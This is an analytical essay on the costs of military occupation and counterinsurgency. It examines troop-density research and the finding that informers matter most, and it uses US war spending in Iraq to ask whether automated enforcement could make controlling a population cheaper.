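# The cost of occupying a population, and whether automated enforcement removes it

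## What an occupier pays for

Occupation is the forcible control of a territory and its people by a power they did not choose. It usually follows a war, and conquerors have often found it more expensive than the war. Commanders can surrender on behalf of a defeated army, but nobody can do so for a whole population, and some people may go on resisting for years after the last battle. The victor therefore keeps a garrison of troops to hold the territory and adds police, officials, informers and prisons. Much of the cost is pay for people who watch other people. Over the past century, occupiers and governments have tried to cut this cost with aircraft, sensors, cameras and drones. Advances in AI have raised the prospect of automated enforcement, in which machines detect, identify or punish with little or no human labour for each case.

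International law uses a narrower definition of occupation. Article 42 of the 1907 Hague Regulations treats a territory as occupied when a hostile army actually has authority over it, and only where the army can exercise that authority. *Occupation and international humanitarian law*, a guide by lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the rules apply whether or not the occupation is lawful or anyone fights back. The wider definition also covers a government that holds part of its own population by force. Such a government has a different legal position but has to do much the same work.

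Insurgency is a lasting armed struggle by a non-state group that hides among civilians and avoids open battle, and counterinsurgency is the military, police and political work of defeating it. The US doctrine manual *Counterinsurgency* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) defines insurgency slightly more broadly, as organised subversion and violence that seizes, nullifies or challenges political control of a region. According to the manual, the United States commonly enters a counterinsurgency either because a partner government asks for help or because it has itself removed a hostile government in a conventional war and must now provide security and a new government. In the second case, the expensive part comes after the army has won the conventional war. People can also resist without weapons through non-cooperation, which means withholding work, payment, information or obedience, and a garrison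 trained for battle may be able to do little about it.

### The work of holding a population

An occupier has to find its opponents, punish or deter them, protect its supporters and property, and keep daily life running. Local officials, police and firms can do much of this work, which is called collaboration when they do it on the occupier's orders. An enforcer is any person or machine that watches, patrols, arrests or punishes for the occupier.

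Administration is partly a legal duty. According to the ICRC guide, an occupying power must maintain public order as far as possible, respect most existing laws, and ensure food, medical care and public health to the fullest extent of its means. An occupier that ignored the law would still have to do some of this if it wanted anything from the territory, because mines and railways stop running when their workers aren't fed.

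Protecting a population requires people who stay in place. In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, the political scientist Kalyvas (2006) distinguishes the areas that each side controls day and night from the contested areas between them, where a garrison may rule in daylight and guerrillas may take reprisals after dark. He describes one area of the German-occupied Soviet Union where a security force of under 1,700 covered 43,000 square miles and over 1,500 villages and collective farms, about one man for each settlement. Only 300 of the men were assigned to pursue partisans. A German security division reported in 1943 that partisans reoccupied cleared areas whenever the troops left. General Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, later argued that a permanent presence in every district would have taken "literally millions of men".

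### Why finding is the hard part

Soldiers can usually defeat a small guerrilla band once they have found it. Finding it is hard because fighters, spies and agents live among civilians and look like them. Kalyvas calls this the identification problem. An Indian officer in Kashmir told a journalist that very few militants were left. Asked why the government then kept half a million men there, he answered, "you don't know who they are."

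The CIA estimated that American and allied forces carried out nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968, and that fewer than one in a hundred met the enemy. In one month of 1964, government forces there ran 59,996 minor operations and made 451 contacts, or one for every 133 operations. Peru spent more than $10 million in 1965 to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas, or some $100,000 for each of them. Kalyvas gathered these cases from wars in which the searching went badly, so they cannot show what a typical campaign requires. They do show why planners count troops per inhabitant rather than per insurgent: a patrol that cannot tell insurgents from other inhabitants has to search everyone, however few insurgents there are.

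The people who can tell them apart are mostly neighbours, relatives and comrades. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more members to betrayal within its own ranks than to German action. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the book that contains Kalyvas's chapter, explains that denunciation occurs in nearly every civil war because asking individuals is the best way to get detailed information.

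The economist Eli Berman and the political scientists Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter put information from civilians at the centre of a formal model in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (2011). In the model, rebels choose how much violence to commit, the government chooses how hard to fight and how many public services to provide, and civilians choose how much to tell the government about the rebels. Civilians weigh the benefits of government control against the risk that the rebels will retaliate. The government can therefore get more information by providing clinics, repaired roads and protection, and that information reduces violence. Berman and his colleagues tested the model on Iraq and found that reconstruction spending reduced insurgent violence, particularly from the summer of 2007.

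Kalyvas puts less weight on what civilians want and more on who controls the village. He argues that behaviour is a poor guide to loyalty in such wars. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, the communists reported that 90 percent of the villagers actively supported them, while the government's village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted in its election. People did what the side watching them required. On this view, informers come forward only where the occupier is strong enough to protect them. The problem is circular, because the occupier needs their information to gain control in the first place. The two accounts recommend different spending, one on services and the other on a permanent presence, but in both, civilians have the information the occupier lacks.

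### Selective and indiscriminate punishment

How an occupier can punish depends on what it knows. To punish selectively, it must know who resisted. Without that knowledge, it can still punish indiscriminately, by targeting a group or place regardless of what each person did. In March 1944 the German authorities in Greece announced that they would hang three residents of the nearest village after any act of sabotage, unless someone produced the saboteurs within 48 hours or the villagers could show that they had actively discouraged the attack. The threat was meant to make villagers search for the saboteurs on the Germans' behalf. It also required few resources, and Kalyvas thinks this is the main reason armies keep punishing this way even though so many of their own officers call it self-defeating.

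Two probabilities make the objection to it clear. Let *r* be the chance that the occupier punishes a person who resists, *c* the chance that it punishes a person who complies, and *S* the severity of the punishment. The safety that a person gains by complying is then

(*r* − *c*) × *S*

Suppose that with good information, a resister's chance of being punished is *r* = 0.30 and a complier's is *c* = 0.01. Complying is safer, and harsher punishment increases its advantage. If soldiers instead shoot one villager in ten at random, *r* and *c* are both 0.10, and the difference is zero however severe the punishment. The difference can even be negative. Kalyvas draws on the sociologist Jan Gross's study of occupied Poland, where joining the resistance was the safer choice for some people because members of the underground had better identity papers than others, had rehearsed their answers to police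 questions, and had an organisation that would hide them or bribe officials to free them.

Kalyvas conjectures that indiscriminate violence backfires in civil war, but the evidence is mostly testimony, and nobody knows how many people would have joined the guerrillas without the reprisals. In one contrary case, a Vietcong official said that his movement grew weaker in villages that the government shelled often, perhaps because it could no longer protect anyone there. The argument depends on frightened people having a rival to turn to. Where one side is overwhelmingly stronger and no rival can shelter anybody, terror may produce obedience, or at least passivity. Even then, the law of occupation bans collective punishment, hostage-taking and reprisals against protected persons.

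Selective punishment can be harsh and widespread. By one estimate, the Vietcong selectively assassinated as many as 50,000 people over a decade and a half. Selective punishment works only if the public believes the occupier is choosing its targets correctly, so an error not only harms the person wrongly punished but also shows everyone else that compliance may not keep them safe.

### The ordinary police ratio

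Every state watches and punishes to some extent, so peacetime policing gives a baseline. The United Nations' *State of crime and criminal justice worldwide* (2010) puts the median at about 300 police officers per 100,000 inhabitants in 2006, or 3 per 1,000. Only four countries reported fewer than 1 per 1,000. The count is rough, because some countries include border guards, customs officers or military police and others don't. Wahl's *Eurostat Statistics on Prisons in 2022* gives a similar average for the European Union, 341 per 100,000 for 2020 to 2022. Adding the UN's worldwide medians for prosecutors, judges and prison staff raises the baseline by roughly 0.7 per 1,000.

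Three officers can serve a thousand people because most people obey most laws unwatched and many help the police. Victims and witnesses report crimes, though far from always. In the surveys that the United Nations report cites, 48 percent of victims of armed assault in Western and Central Europe had told the police, against about 30 percent in South America. The report notes that low figures can reflect distrust or fear of the authorities. It also found no correlation across countries between police officers per person and suspects per person. This is weak evidence because the data are so uneven, but it fits the argument about information, since adding officers does not by itself reveal who committed a crime.

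An occupier starts without much of this help. The usual measure of its effort is troop density, the number of soldiers and police, foreign and local, per 1,000 inhabitants in the area of operations. Military planners often quote 20 per 1,000 for counterinsurgency, nearly seven times the ordinary police ratio.

### The cost formula

A simple sum puts these pieces together:

**yearly cost = P × d × w + A + L**

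P is the population, d is the number of enforcers per inhabitant (troop density divided by 1,000), and w is the yearly cost of one enforcer. A is the cost of equipment and administration, including armoured vehicles and tax clerks' salaries. L is the value of the output and property that the occupier loses to resistance, including bombings and strikes.

European police budgets suggest a value for w of about €100,000 per officer. This comes from dividing average EU spending on policing in 2023, which the Law Society of Ireland reports as €342 per inhabitant, by 341 officers per 100,000 people. The figure already includes ordinary police cars and buildings, so A should cover only costs beyond those in police budgets. A soldier whom the occupier must ship, feed and supply abroad will cost a good deal more.

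Now take an invented country of 10 million people, with invented values for A and L.

| | 3 enforcers per 1,000 | 20 enforcers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcers (P × d) | 30,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost of enforcers (P × d × w) | €3 billion | €20 billion |
| Equipment and administration (A) | €2 billion | €2 billion |
| Losses to resistance (L) | €10 billion | €2 billion |
| Yearly cost | €15 billion | €24 billion |

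The larger force costs €17 billion more and prevents €8 billion in losses, so in money terms this occupier would do better to tolerate much of the sabotage. It can do so only while it still holds the country. Below some density, the guerrillas govern the villages and the calculation no longer describes an occupation. L also depends on what the occupier wants. A power that needs the country's factories loses heavily in a general strike, while one that wants only a naval base may lose little. The formula leaves out whatever the occupier takes in taxes or goods, and it counts the occupier's dead only as far as they raise the cost of recruiting and compensation.

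We also can't tell from d how many enforcers are on the street. The strategist Edward Luttwak, whom Kalyvas cites, estimated in 2003 that only 56,000 of the 133,000 American personnel in Iraq were combat-trained troops available for security duties. He estimated that no more than 28,000 were on patrol at any one time, which means the occupier was paying for almost five people for each one on patrol.

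Machines could lower w, d or L, and each claim needs its own evidence. A machine that does a sentry's work for less money lowers w. Cameras that let one officer watch ten streets lower d. L falls only if people resist less or their resistance does less damage, and a workforce that stays at home can be just as costly under perfect surveillance. In the example with 20 enforcers per 1,000, halving either w or d would save €10 billion a year, while halving L would save €1 billion. The cost of the machines and the technicians who repair them goes into A, and if that added €10 billion a year, it would cancel the saving from halving w or d. Whether machines can lower d very far depends on the identification problem. A camera can record every face in a market, but to replace the informer it would also have to supply what the neighbours know about those people.

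## How many troops past campaigns needed

The larger force in the example had 20 enforcers for every 1,000 inhabitants because military planners have quoted that figure since the 1990s. The evidence for it is weaker than its wide use suggests. If half that density were enough, an occupation would be much cheaper even before automation, and machines would have less labour to replace.

### Where the figure came from

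Most writers trace the practice of setting troop numbers by population to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). Quinlivan worked at RAND, a research organisation that does many studies for the American armed forces, and he wanted to know how many troops the United States would need to restore order in a failed state. He argued that the number should depend on the size of the population, because soldiers have to protect and control the inhabitants however many guerrillas there are.

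He compared ordinary policing with six operations. The American constabulary in occupied Germany had 2.2 men per 1,000 people, about the same ratio as police in the United States. The United Nations force in Cambodia in the early 1990s had no higher a ratio, and it could not protect or coerce anyone outside the large towns. India had 5.7 per 1,000 in Punjab during its campaign against Sikh militants, and the United States had 6.6 in the Dominican Republic in 1965. Only the British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland reached about 20.

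Quinlivan described his cases as suggestive and pointed out that they did not all end in success. He treated a large enough force as necessary but no guarantee of success, and he did not call 20 per 1,000 a minimum. Later readers stated the finding more firmly. In the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), a review of this research, the historian Shawn Woodford credits Quinlivan with 13 cases and the conclusion that success required 20 per 1,000. The text of Quinlivan's article discusses fewer cases and sets no such requirement. In 2003, however, Quinlivan applied the ratio to Iraq and arrived at 500,000 foreign troops for 25 million people.

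His article also describes the cost of replacing soldiers who go home after a tour, which troop density doesn't include. With six-month tours, an army that has a fifth of its soldiers deployed can give each of them 24 months at home, while an army that has a third deployed can give them only 12. Suppose 80,000 of the 200,000 enforcers in the invented country are foreign soldiers. To give them two years between tours, the occupier needs an army of 400,000. If it keeps the other 320,000 only for the occupation, their pay belongs in *w*, and each foreign soldier on the ground costs five salaries.

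The US Army and Marine Corps put a troop ratio into doctrine in December 2006, in the field manual FM 3-24. The manual rejected the older practice of planning for 10 or 15 soldiers per insurgent and preferred to count troops per inhabitant. It said that most recommendations fell between 20 and 25 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and that 20 was "often considered the minimum", but that any fixed ratio depended heavily on the situation. When researchers later asked about the ratio, the manual's writers replied that planners needed some benchmark but that the research was too uncertain for a stronger endorsement.

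Journalists and officials repeated the number without the caution, but it did not last long in doctrine. The joint manual of 2009 still recommended density as a measure but gave no figure, and it advised commanders who could not get enough troops to consider limited objectives or a longer campaign. According to the Dupuy Institute, the revised manuals of 2013 and 2014 contained no guidance on force levels. Woodford thinks the armed forces probably dropped the number because more careful studies had appeared.

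### McGrath's criticism

One of those studies, McGrath's *Boots on the Ground* (2006), came from inside the army. McGrath objected that many of Quinlivan's troop numbers were too high and that he counted local forces inconsistently. For Malaya in 1952, Quinlivan counted 40,000 regular soldiers, where most sources give about 30,000. He then reached 20 per 1,000 by adding some 71,000 local police and special constables, although British commanders at the time insisted that police were no substitute for soldiers. McGrath thought it was right to include the police, but objected that Quinlivan's later versions of the theory counted only international forces and kept the same ratio.

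Using only foreign soldiers to reach 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants makes an occupation much more expensive. By Quinlivan's numbers, the British had about 7 regular soldiers per 1,000 in Malaya. A planner who asks for 20 therefore needs nearly three times as many regulars for the same population, and is replacing local constables, the cheapest people in the campaign, with the most expensive.

McGrath, a historian at the army's Combat Studies Institute, compared operations that he judged successful, from the Philippines in 1899 to Kosovo a century later. They averaged 10.76 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, not counting local forces, and only Kosovo exceeded 20. Armies have therefore often succeeded with fewer than 20, but the comparison can't show what separates success from failure, because McGrath left out the failures. His sample also includes Germany, Austria and Japan after 1945, where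 hardly anyone took up arms against the occupiers.

### Forty-one campaigns

Researchers need to study defeats as well as victories to find out whether troop density affects the outcome. *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (2010) examines 41 counterinsurgencies since the Second World War. Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues wrote it at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research centre, after the Pentagon asked them how many ground troops it might need in future wars. For each campaign, they used the troop density when the force was largest.

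They then used logistic regression, a method that fits an S-shaped curve to events with two possible outcomes. If *D* is the number of troops per 1,000 inhabitants, their curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(0.766 − 0.047*D*))

The curve gives a 50 percent chance of success at 16 troops per 1,000 people, 54 percent at 20, and 75 percent at 40. In a country of 10 million, raising the chance from 50 to 75 percent would take 240,000 more enforcers and, at the European police cost, about €24 billion more each year. The curve also gives about a 32 percent chance of success with no troops, so it is a poor guide outside the range of the data.

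Kneece and colleagues defined success generously, counting any campaign in which the insurgents did not defeat the government or occupier militarily, even if the insurgents later got what they wanted. French Algeria and the American war in Vietnam both count as successes because the team classed their outcomes as indecisive. The team said they were interested in what soldiers could achieve, and that politics decided the rest. This definition makes their results less useful to an occupier that wants to keep the country.

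The statistical result also depends on this choice. When the team tested density together with four other factors, the *p*-value for avoiding defeat was 0.011, meaning a relationship at least that strong would appear by chance about once in ninety tries if density had no effect. For outright victory the *p*-value was 0.251, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

The summary at the front of the study miscounts the campaigns. It describes 17 cases below 20 per 1,000, eight between 20 and 40, and 18 at 40 or more, which makes 43. The table of campaigns in the appendix gives these totals:

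| Troops per 1,000 | Campaigns | Won | Indecisive | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 to 40 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Above 40 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Forces below 20 per 1,000 lost far more often than larger ones. Above 20, additional troops made no clear difference. Eight of the nine forces between 20 and 40 avoided defeat, compared with 13 of the 16 above 40. The team concluded that an occupier might need 40 to 50 per 1,000 to be confident of success, but it based this conclusion on the fitted curve and the faulty count, and the campaign results give it little support.

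Some of the study's troop figures are also inconsistent. One table gives Peru 43 troops per 1,000, while another gives it 12. For Vietnam the two figures are 91 and 63. With only 41 campaigns, a few such discrepancies could alter the result. Kneece and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship loses statistical significance if one uses whole national populations, stops counting indecisive outcomes as successes, or accepts other researchers' verdicts on five disputed wars.

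The IDA team compared five research groups' verdicts on 36 conflicts and found that all five agreed on only 11. Most groups recorded French Algeria, Vietnam and East Timor as defeats for the government side. Only the IDA team called Portugal's wars in Angola and Mozambique indecisive, reasoning that Portuguese forces held most of the territory until a change of regime in Lisbon ended the wars. If those five wars count as defeats, forces above 20 per 1,000 inhabitants lost nine of their 25 campaigns instead of four.

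### A larger sample

Jeffrey Friedman (2011), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, studied 171 campaigns since the First World War, of which the government or occupier won 62. He started from an existing list of insurgencies and consulted 400 further sources for the size of the forces and the areas they were trying to control. Friedman found that denser forces succeeded more often, a result that held across a range of statistical tests. He found no threshold, at 20 per 1,000 inhabitants or anywhere else, beyond which the odds improved sharply. Fewer than 40 percent of the forces above 20 per 1,000 won, barely better than the 36 percent for the whole sample.

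The effect was also small. In the model in the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II*, raising the force from 5 to 80 per 1,000 increased the chance of success by less than 15 percent. On the IDA curve, the same increase raises the chance from 37 to 95 percent. In the invented country, that increase would require 750,000 more enforcers and cost an additional €75 billion a year.

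Much of the gap between the two studies comes from the definition of "success". Kneece and colleagues counted 27 of their 41 campaigns as successes, but the government side won only 18. When they tested for victory alone, they too found no reliable relationship with troop levels. The two studies therefore disagree less about winning than a comparison of their headline numbers would imply. A large force may be better at preventing a military collapse than at winning the war.

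The studies also use different sets of cases. The IDA team could include only wars for which the army's database had good troop figures, and they warned that these wars might not be typical. Friedman's sample is four times as large and goes back another generation.

Then there is the population in the denominator. Both studies use the area of operations, but somebody has to decide who lives in it. In Malaya, where the insurgents came mostly from the Chinese minority, Kneece and colleagues removed the Malay majority from the count because the insurgents had no influence over it. They removed the Protestants of Northern Ireland for the same reason. Malaya shows how far such decisions can move the result:

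| Forces counted in Malaya, early 1950s | Population counted | Troops per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 soldiers, the figure McGrath prefers | 5.5 million | 5 |
| 40,000 soldiers, Quinlivan's figure | 5.5 million | 7 |
| Quinlivan's soldiers, police and special constables | 5.5 million | 20 |
| The same, with 210,000 part-time Home Guards | 5.5 million | 58 |
| Soldiers and police in the IDA data | 2.75 million | 39 |

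These figures all describe the same successful campaign. Planners who use a ratio have to use its definitions too, but the sources behind the 20 per 1,000 in FM 3-24 did not use a common definition.

Other researchers have proposed even lower figures. A team led by the diplomat James Dobbins recommended a density in the low teens of soldiers per 1,000 people, as did McGrath. In a 2009 study, researchers at the Center for Army Analysis, an American military research office, set the minimum at 2.8 per 1,000, slightly below the median peacetime police force. They recommended more soldiers as violence rose.

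### Troops per insurgent and per square kilometre

Before Quinlivan, soldiers usually compared their numbers with the enemy's rather than with the population. Several studies have found that this older measure, the force ratio, predicts outcomes better than density. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 conflicts and found that governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won, while those with two or fewer usually lost. It found no link between density and outcome. The effect of the force ratio depended heavily on the cause of the rebellion. Against broadly popular insurgencies, governments lost every time they had five or fewer troops per insurgent and won three-quarters of the time with ten or more. The ratio hardly mattered where the insurgents had a narrow political or ideological base.

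Researchers at the British defence ministry's laboratory found a weaker link between troop numbers and victory in 34 conflicts. A force with ten troops per insurgent had a 47 percent chance of winning, and one with a hundred had a 77 percent chance. A RAND study of 89 insurgencies found that higher ratios favoured governments, though not strongly. In Friedman's data, the ratio was statistically significant only after he controlled for other factors.

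Kneece and colleagues distrust all of these results because nobody knows how many insurgents there were. The numbers are mostly guesses by the side fighting them. In half of the cases in both the American and the British databases, the two estimates of insurgent strength differ by a factor of two. It is also unclear whether to count people other than full-time fighters, such as a teenager paid to bury one bomb or a woman who smuggles supplies.

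The ratio of troops to insurgents is also partly a result of how the war is going. It rises when a losing movement sheds members and falls when a movement about to take power attracts recruits. High ratios would therefore go with government victory in past wars even if extra soldiers did nothing to cause it. An occupier that is still planning cannot calculate the ratio at all, because the insurgency does not yet exist.

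The remaining measure is troops per square kilometre. The German force in the occupied Soviet Union that Kalyvas described, for example, had only about one man for every 65 square kilometres. Neither Friedman nor the IDA team found any relationship between this measure and outcomes, although it seems reasonable that a large country would need more soldiers to guard its roads, borders and pipelines.

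A ratio based on area can make a better-staffed force look weaker. McGrath reports that Houston had about three police officers per 1,000 residents in the early 2000s, more than Los Angeles, but only half as many per square mile, because its people lived further apart. Area still affects the cost formula through *A*, because the same number of enforcers need more vehicles, fuel and outposts when the population is scattered.

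Of the three, density is the most useful for budgeting because an occupier can count the inhabitants in advance, but it is not necessarily the best explanation of who wins.

### Hard wars attract more troops

These correlations don't show how much an occupier would gain by adding soldiers, because governments send large forces to the wars that are going badly. For example, an occupier might have a 60 percent chance of winning an easy war with 10 troops per 1,000, and a 50 percent chance of winning a harder war with 40 per 1,000. With only 10 per 1,000, its chance in the harder war would have been 20 percent. The extra troops raised that chance by 30 percentage points, but a comparison of the two wars would suggest that they lowered it. This kind of selection could explain why the effect Friedman found is so small.

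Selection can also work in the opposite direction. The IDA team recorded each force at its peak, and a government that survives for decades has more time to reach a high one. Colombia's war began in 1964 and its force peaked in 2006, at 40 per 1,000. Cuba's government fell within three years, and its force never exceeded 10 per 1,000. Colombia could build up its force only because its government had survived, so comparing the two can make density look more important to survival than it was. Richer and better organised states can also field more troops, and they have other advantages. Nobody has measured how far these biases cancel out.

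Kneece and colleagues found that forces with a large contingent from developed countries were less likely to avoid defeat than other forces of the same density. They suggested that these wars may be harder from the start, because Western governments tend to send combat troops only after other kinds of help have failed. They also suggested that foreign soldiers do worse because they struggle with the language and customs, and because many inhabitants see them as occupiers. RAND's *The Value and Limitations of Minimalist Stabilization Efforts* reports that large military interventions seem to offer better odds of avoiding defeat than small ones, but that there have been too few large ones to support broad conclusions.

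Comparisons within a single war remove some of these problems, because the enemy, the country and the army stay roughly the same. Researchers who met at the IDA in December 2009 recommended them for that reason. The IDA study compares three Iraqi towns in 2005 and 2006. Attacks increased in Ramadi, which had 7 American and Iraqi troops per 1,000 residents. They fell by 54 percent in Tal Afar, which had 29, and by more than 70 percent in Al Qaim, which had 16. A company commander in Ramadi said that his men could not convince people they would stay, and that insurgents came back to punish anyone who had cooperated. His account is consistent with Kalyvas's argument that informers need protection. But three towns are a very small sample, and attacks fell most in Al Qaim, which had little more than half the troop density of Tal Afar. Iraqis made up about 60 percent of the force in Al Qaim, a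 larger share than in either of the other towns.

### Armies in vehicles

Who the troops are and how they travel may matter as much as their number. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson (2009) tried to explain why states usually defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so much less often in the twentieth. Using 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, they found that armies were more likely to lose if they were more mechanised, with more vehicles per soldier, if they were occupying forces, or if their opponents had outside support.

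Lyall and Wilson's explanation is that mechanised armies learn less about who is who in the population, and so find it harder to punish selectively. Nineteenth-century soldiers marched through villages and got much of their food there, so they had to deal with the inhabitants every day. A mechanised army brings its fuel and food from depots, lives on large bases and sees the population through the windows of its vehicles. To check this explanation, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne Division, which had fewer vehicles and patrolled more on foot, gained better local knowledge than the mechanised 4th Infantry Division.

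The comparison is suggestive, but the divisions served in different provinces, and the 4th Infantry Division's area included Saddam Hussein's home region. The historical trend also has other possible explanations. Armies acquired trucks and tanks in the same decades that nationalism spread and colonial rule lost its legitimacy, and the effects of these changes are hard to separate statistically. The result also depends on judgments about who won, and the IDA team found that such judgments, including Lyall and Wilson's, often differ.

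Later researchers have challenged the claim. Smith and Toronto (2010), in *It's All the Rage*, argued that mechanisation does not explain the outcomes. Caverley and Sechser (2017), in *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, found that civil conflicts tended to end sooner when governments could combine mechanised ground forces with air power. This does not directly refute Lyall and Wilson, since a short war can still end in defeat, but it makes it difficult to maintain that machines are simply a handicap.

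The argument about contact could be right even if the one about vehicles is wrong. Soldiers on foot pick up information while they do other work, and an occupier that replaces them with machines saves their pay but loses that information. This lowers *d*, but it may also shrink the gap between a resister's and a complier's chance of punishment.

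## Iraq from 2003 to 2011: an occupation by expensive soldiers

Most of the foreign troops in Iraq came from the United States, one of the richest countries in the world, and Congress kept a record of what they cost. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad about three weeks later, on 9 April. The occupation legally ended in June 2004, when the Americans handed authority to an Iraqi government. But American troops kept patrolling, arresting people and hunting insurgents for years, and the last of them left in December 2011, more than eight years after the invasion.

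### What each year cost

Amy Belasco, a budget specialist at the US Congressional Research Service, added up the funding for military operations, reconstruction aid, embassy costs and veterans' medical care in each fiscal year (*The Cost of Iraq, Afghanistan, and Other Global War on Terror Operations*, 2014). An American fiscal year starts the previous October.

| Fiscal year | Funding for Iraq ($ billion) | Multiple of 2003 |
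|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| 2004 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| 2005 | 79.1 | 1.6 |
| 2006 | 96.0 | 1.9 |
| 2007 | 130.8 | 2.6 |
| 2008 | 143.9 | 2.8 |
| 2009 | 93.1 | 1.8 |
| 2010 | 64.8 | 1.3 |
| 2011 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
| 2012 to 2014 | 32.8 | 0.6 |

Every year from 2004 to 2010 cost more than the year of the invasion. $764 billion of the $815 billion total (94 percent) came after fiscal 2003. The share that came after Baghdad fell was probably higher, because the 2003 money also paid for nearly six months of occupation.

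Inflation explains little of the increase, since American consumer prices rose by about 17 percent between 2003 and 2008 while yearly funding nearly tripled. A change in accounting explains more. In 2006 the Pentagon widened its definition of a war cost, and equipment purchases for Iraq and Afghanistan together rose from $23 billion that year to $66 billion in 2008. They fell to $35 billion in 2009, the year the White House budget office restored a stricter definition. The peak therefore overstates how much more expensive the occupation had become. But funding had already risen 55 percent between 2003 and 2005, before the change.

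The comparison also understates the cost of conquest, because war funding covers only the extra cost of fighting. The United States invaded with tanks, ships and aircraft that it had bought over decades for other purposes. A country that had to build such a force first would spend far more on the invasion.

### The cost of one soldier

Dividing the Pentagon's war spending in Afghanistan by the number of American troops there gives a quick estimate of what one deployed soldier costs. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. War Costs, Casualties, and Personnel Levels Since 9/11* (2019) puts that spending at $97 billion in fiscal 2011, when about 100,000 American troops were in the country. That is $970,000 per soldier. Belasco estimates $870,000 for the same year by leaving out programmes that don't depend on the number of American troops. The largest of these programmes trained Afghan forces,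 and Congress provided $11.6 billion for it, or about $116,000 per American soldier.

On the same narrower basis, an American soldier in Iraq cost $490,000 in 2005 and $800,000 in 2008. At the exchange rates of those years, this was about €390,000 and €540,000, or four to five times the €100,000 a European police officer costs today.

The figure includes special pay for deployment, transport, fuel, repairs, bases, contractors, and new weapons and vehicles. It leaves out veterans' care, interest on war borrowing, and the ordinary salaries of regular soldiers, which the Pentagon would have paid anyway. Belasco separately counts $12.9 billion for the medical treatment of Iraq veterans up to 2014, but the government did not publish what it paid them in disability benefits, many of which will continue for decades.

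The cost per person also depends on whom one counts. In April 2008 about 224,000 American personnel were assigned to the Iraq operation, including those who supported it from neighbouring countries. Counting all of them lowers the cost from $800,000 to about $560,000 each. The higher figure suits the cost formula better, because only the soldiers inside Iraq could watch or arrest anyone there, and they needed the others to supply them. Luttwak estimated that in 2003 only about one in five of the soldiers inside Iraq was on patrol at any time. If that was still true in 2005, keeping one soldier on patrol cost about $2.3 million a year.

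Between 2005 and 2008 the average number of American troops in Iraq rose by 10 percent, from 143,000 to 157,000, while the cost per soldier rose by 63 percent. The increase in total cost therefore came mainly from *w*, not *d*. Belasco attributes the increase to more intense operations, armoured vehicles, larger bases, more intelligence and communications equipment, wear on older equipment, waste and corruption in contracting, and the change in accounting. The cost per soldier generally did not fall as the force grew, although she had expected it to because soldiers could share bases and supply lines.

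The army lost economies of scale as it withdrew. By 2012, when an average of only 9,200 troops remained, each cost $1.6 million, because the army still had bases to close and equipment to ship home. An occupier that halves its garrison is therefore unlikely to halve its costs in the same year.

### Too few soldiers

A month before the invasion, General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, told a Senate committee that holding Iraq would take "several hundred thousand" soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called the estimate wildly off the mark. He said it was hard to imagine that securing Iraq after Saddam Hussein would take more troops than the war itself.

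Quinlivan's ratio implied 500,000 soldiers for Iraq. A force of 300,000 would have been well short of that, at 12 per 1,000 inhabitants. Between August 2003 and February 2007 the United States usually had 135,000 to 140,000 troops in the country, or about 5.5 per 1,000. Allied and Iraqi forces raised the density. Congress provided more than $21 billion to train and equip the Iraqi forces, but many of their members were new recruits.

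At the 2005 cost per soldier, Shinseki's force would have cost an estimated $147 billion a year with 300,000 soldiers and $245 billion with 500,000. At the 2008 cost per soldier, 500,000 soldiers would have cost $400 billion a year. For comparison, the legal limit on the Pentagon's entire budget outside the wars was $496 billion in 2013. We can't tell whether Shinseki's force would have prevented the insurgency.

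By 2006 Iraq had both a civil war between Sunni and Shiite Arabs and an insurgency against the Americans. In January 2007 President Bush announced the "surge", a reinforcement of roughly 30,000 soldiers under a new commander, General David Petraeus. American troop numbers peaked at 165,000 that November, or 6.6 per 1,000 inhabitants. On the IDA curve, an extra 30,000 soldiers in a country of this size would improve the chance of success by little more than one percentage point.

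But most of the five additional brigades went to Baghdad and its surroundings, according to the Middle East Forum's *Assessing the Surge in Iraq*, which also says the tactics behind the surge called for one soldier to every 40 or 50 inhabitants. If all 30,000 additional soldiers had served in the city, which had about 6 million people, they would have added 5 per 1,000 there. Before the surge, most soldiers had lived on large fortified bases and patrolled in vehicles. Petraeus moved many into small posts among the population and had them patrol on foot, so it is hard to credit the result to troop numbers alone.

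### Why violence fell

The violence killed at least 1,700 Iraqi civilians in May 2007 and about 500 in December. American deaths fell from 126 in May to 23 in December, and averaged fewer than 11 a month from mid-2008 to mid-2011.

*Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) compared the main explanations, using military records of 193,264 violent incidents and interviews with 70 officers from the American-led coalition. The interviews covered 22 of the 25 districts where 90 percent of the violence occurred in 2006.

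Biddle and colleagues found that the location of the violence does not fit one explanation for its decline, which credits the separation of Sunnis and Shiites rather than the troops or their methods. On this account, the two groups fought because each felt threatened by the other in mixed neighbourhoods, and they stopped once militias had driven out the minority in each place. But for most of 2006, insurgents made more attacks in Sunni districts than in mixed ones. Much of the fighting was in the western province of Anbar, where almost everyone was Sunni and there were few Shiites to drive out.

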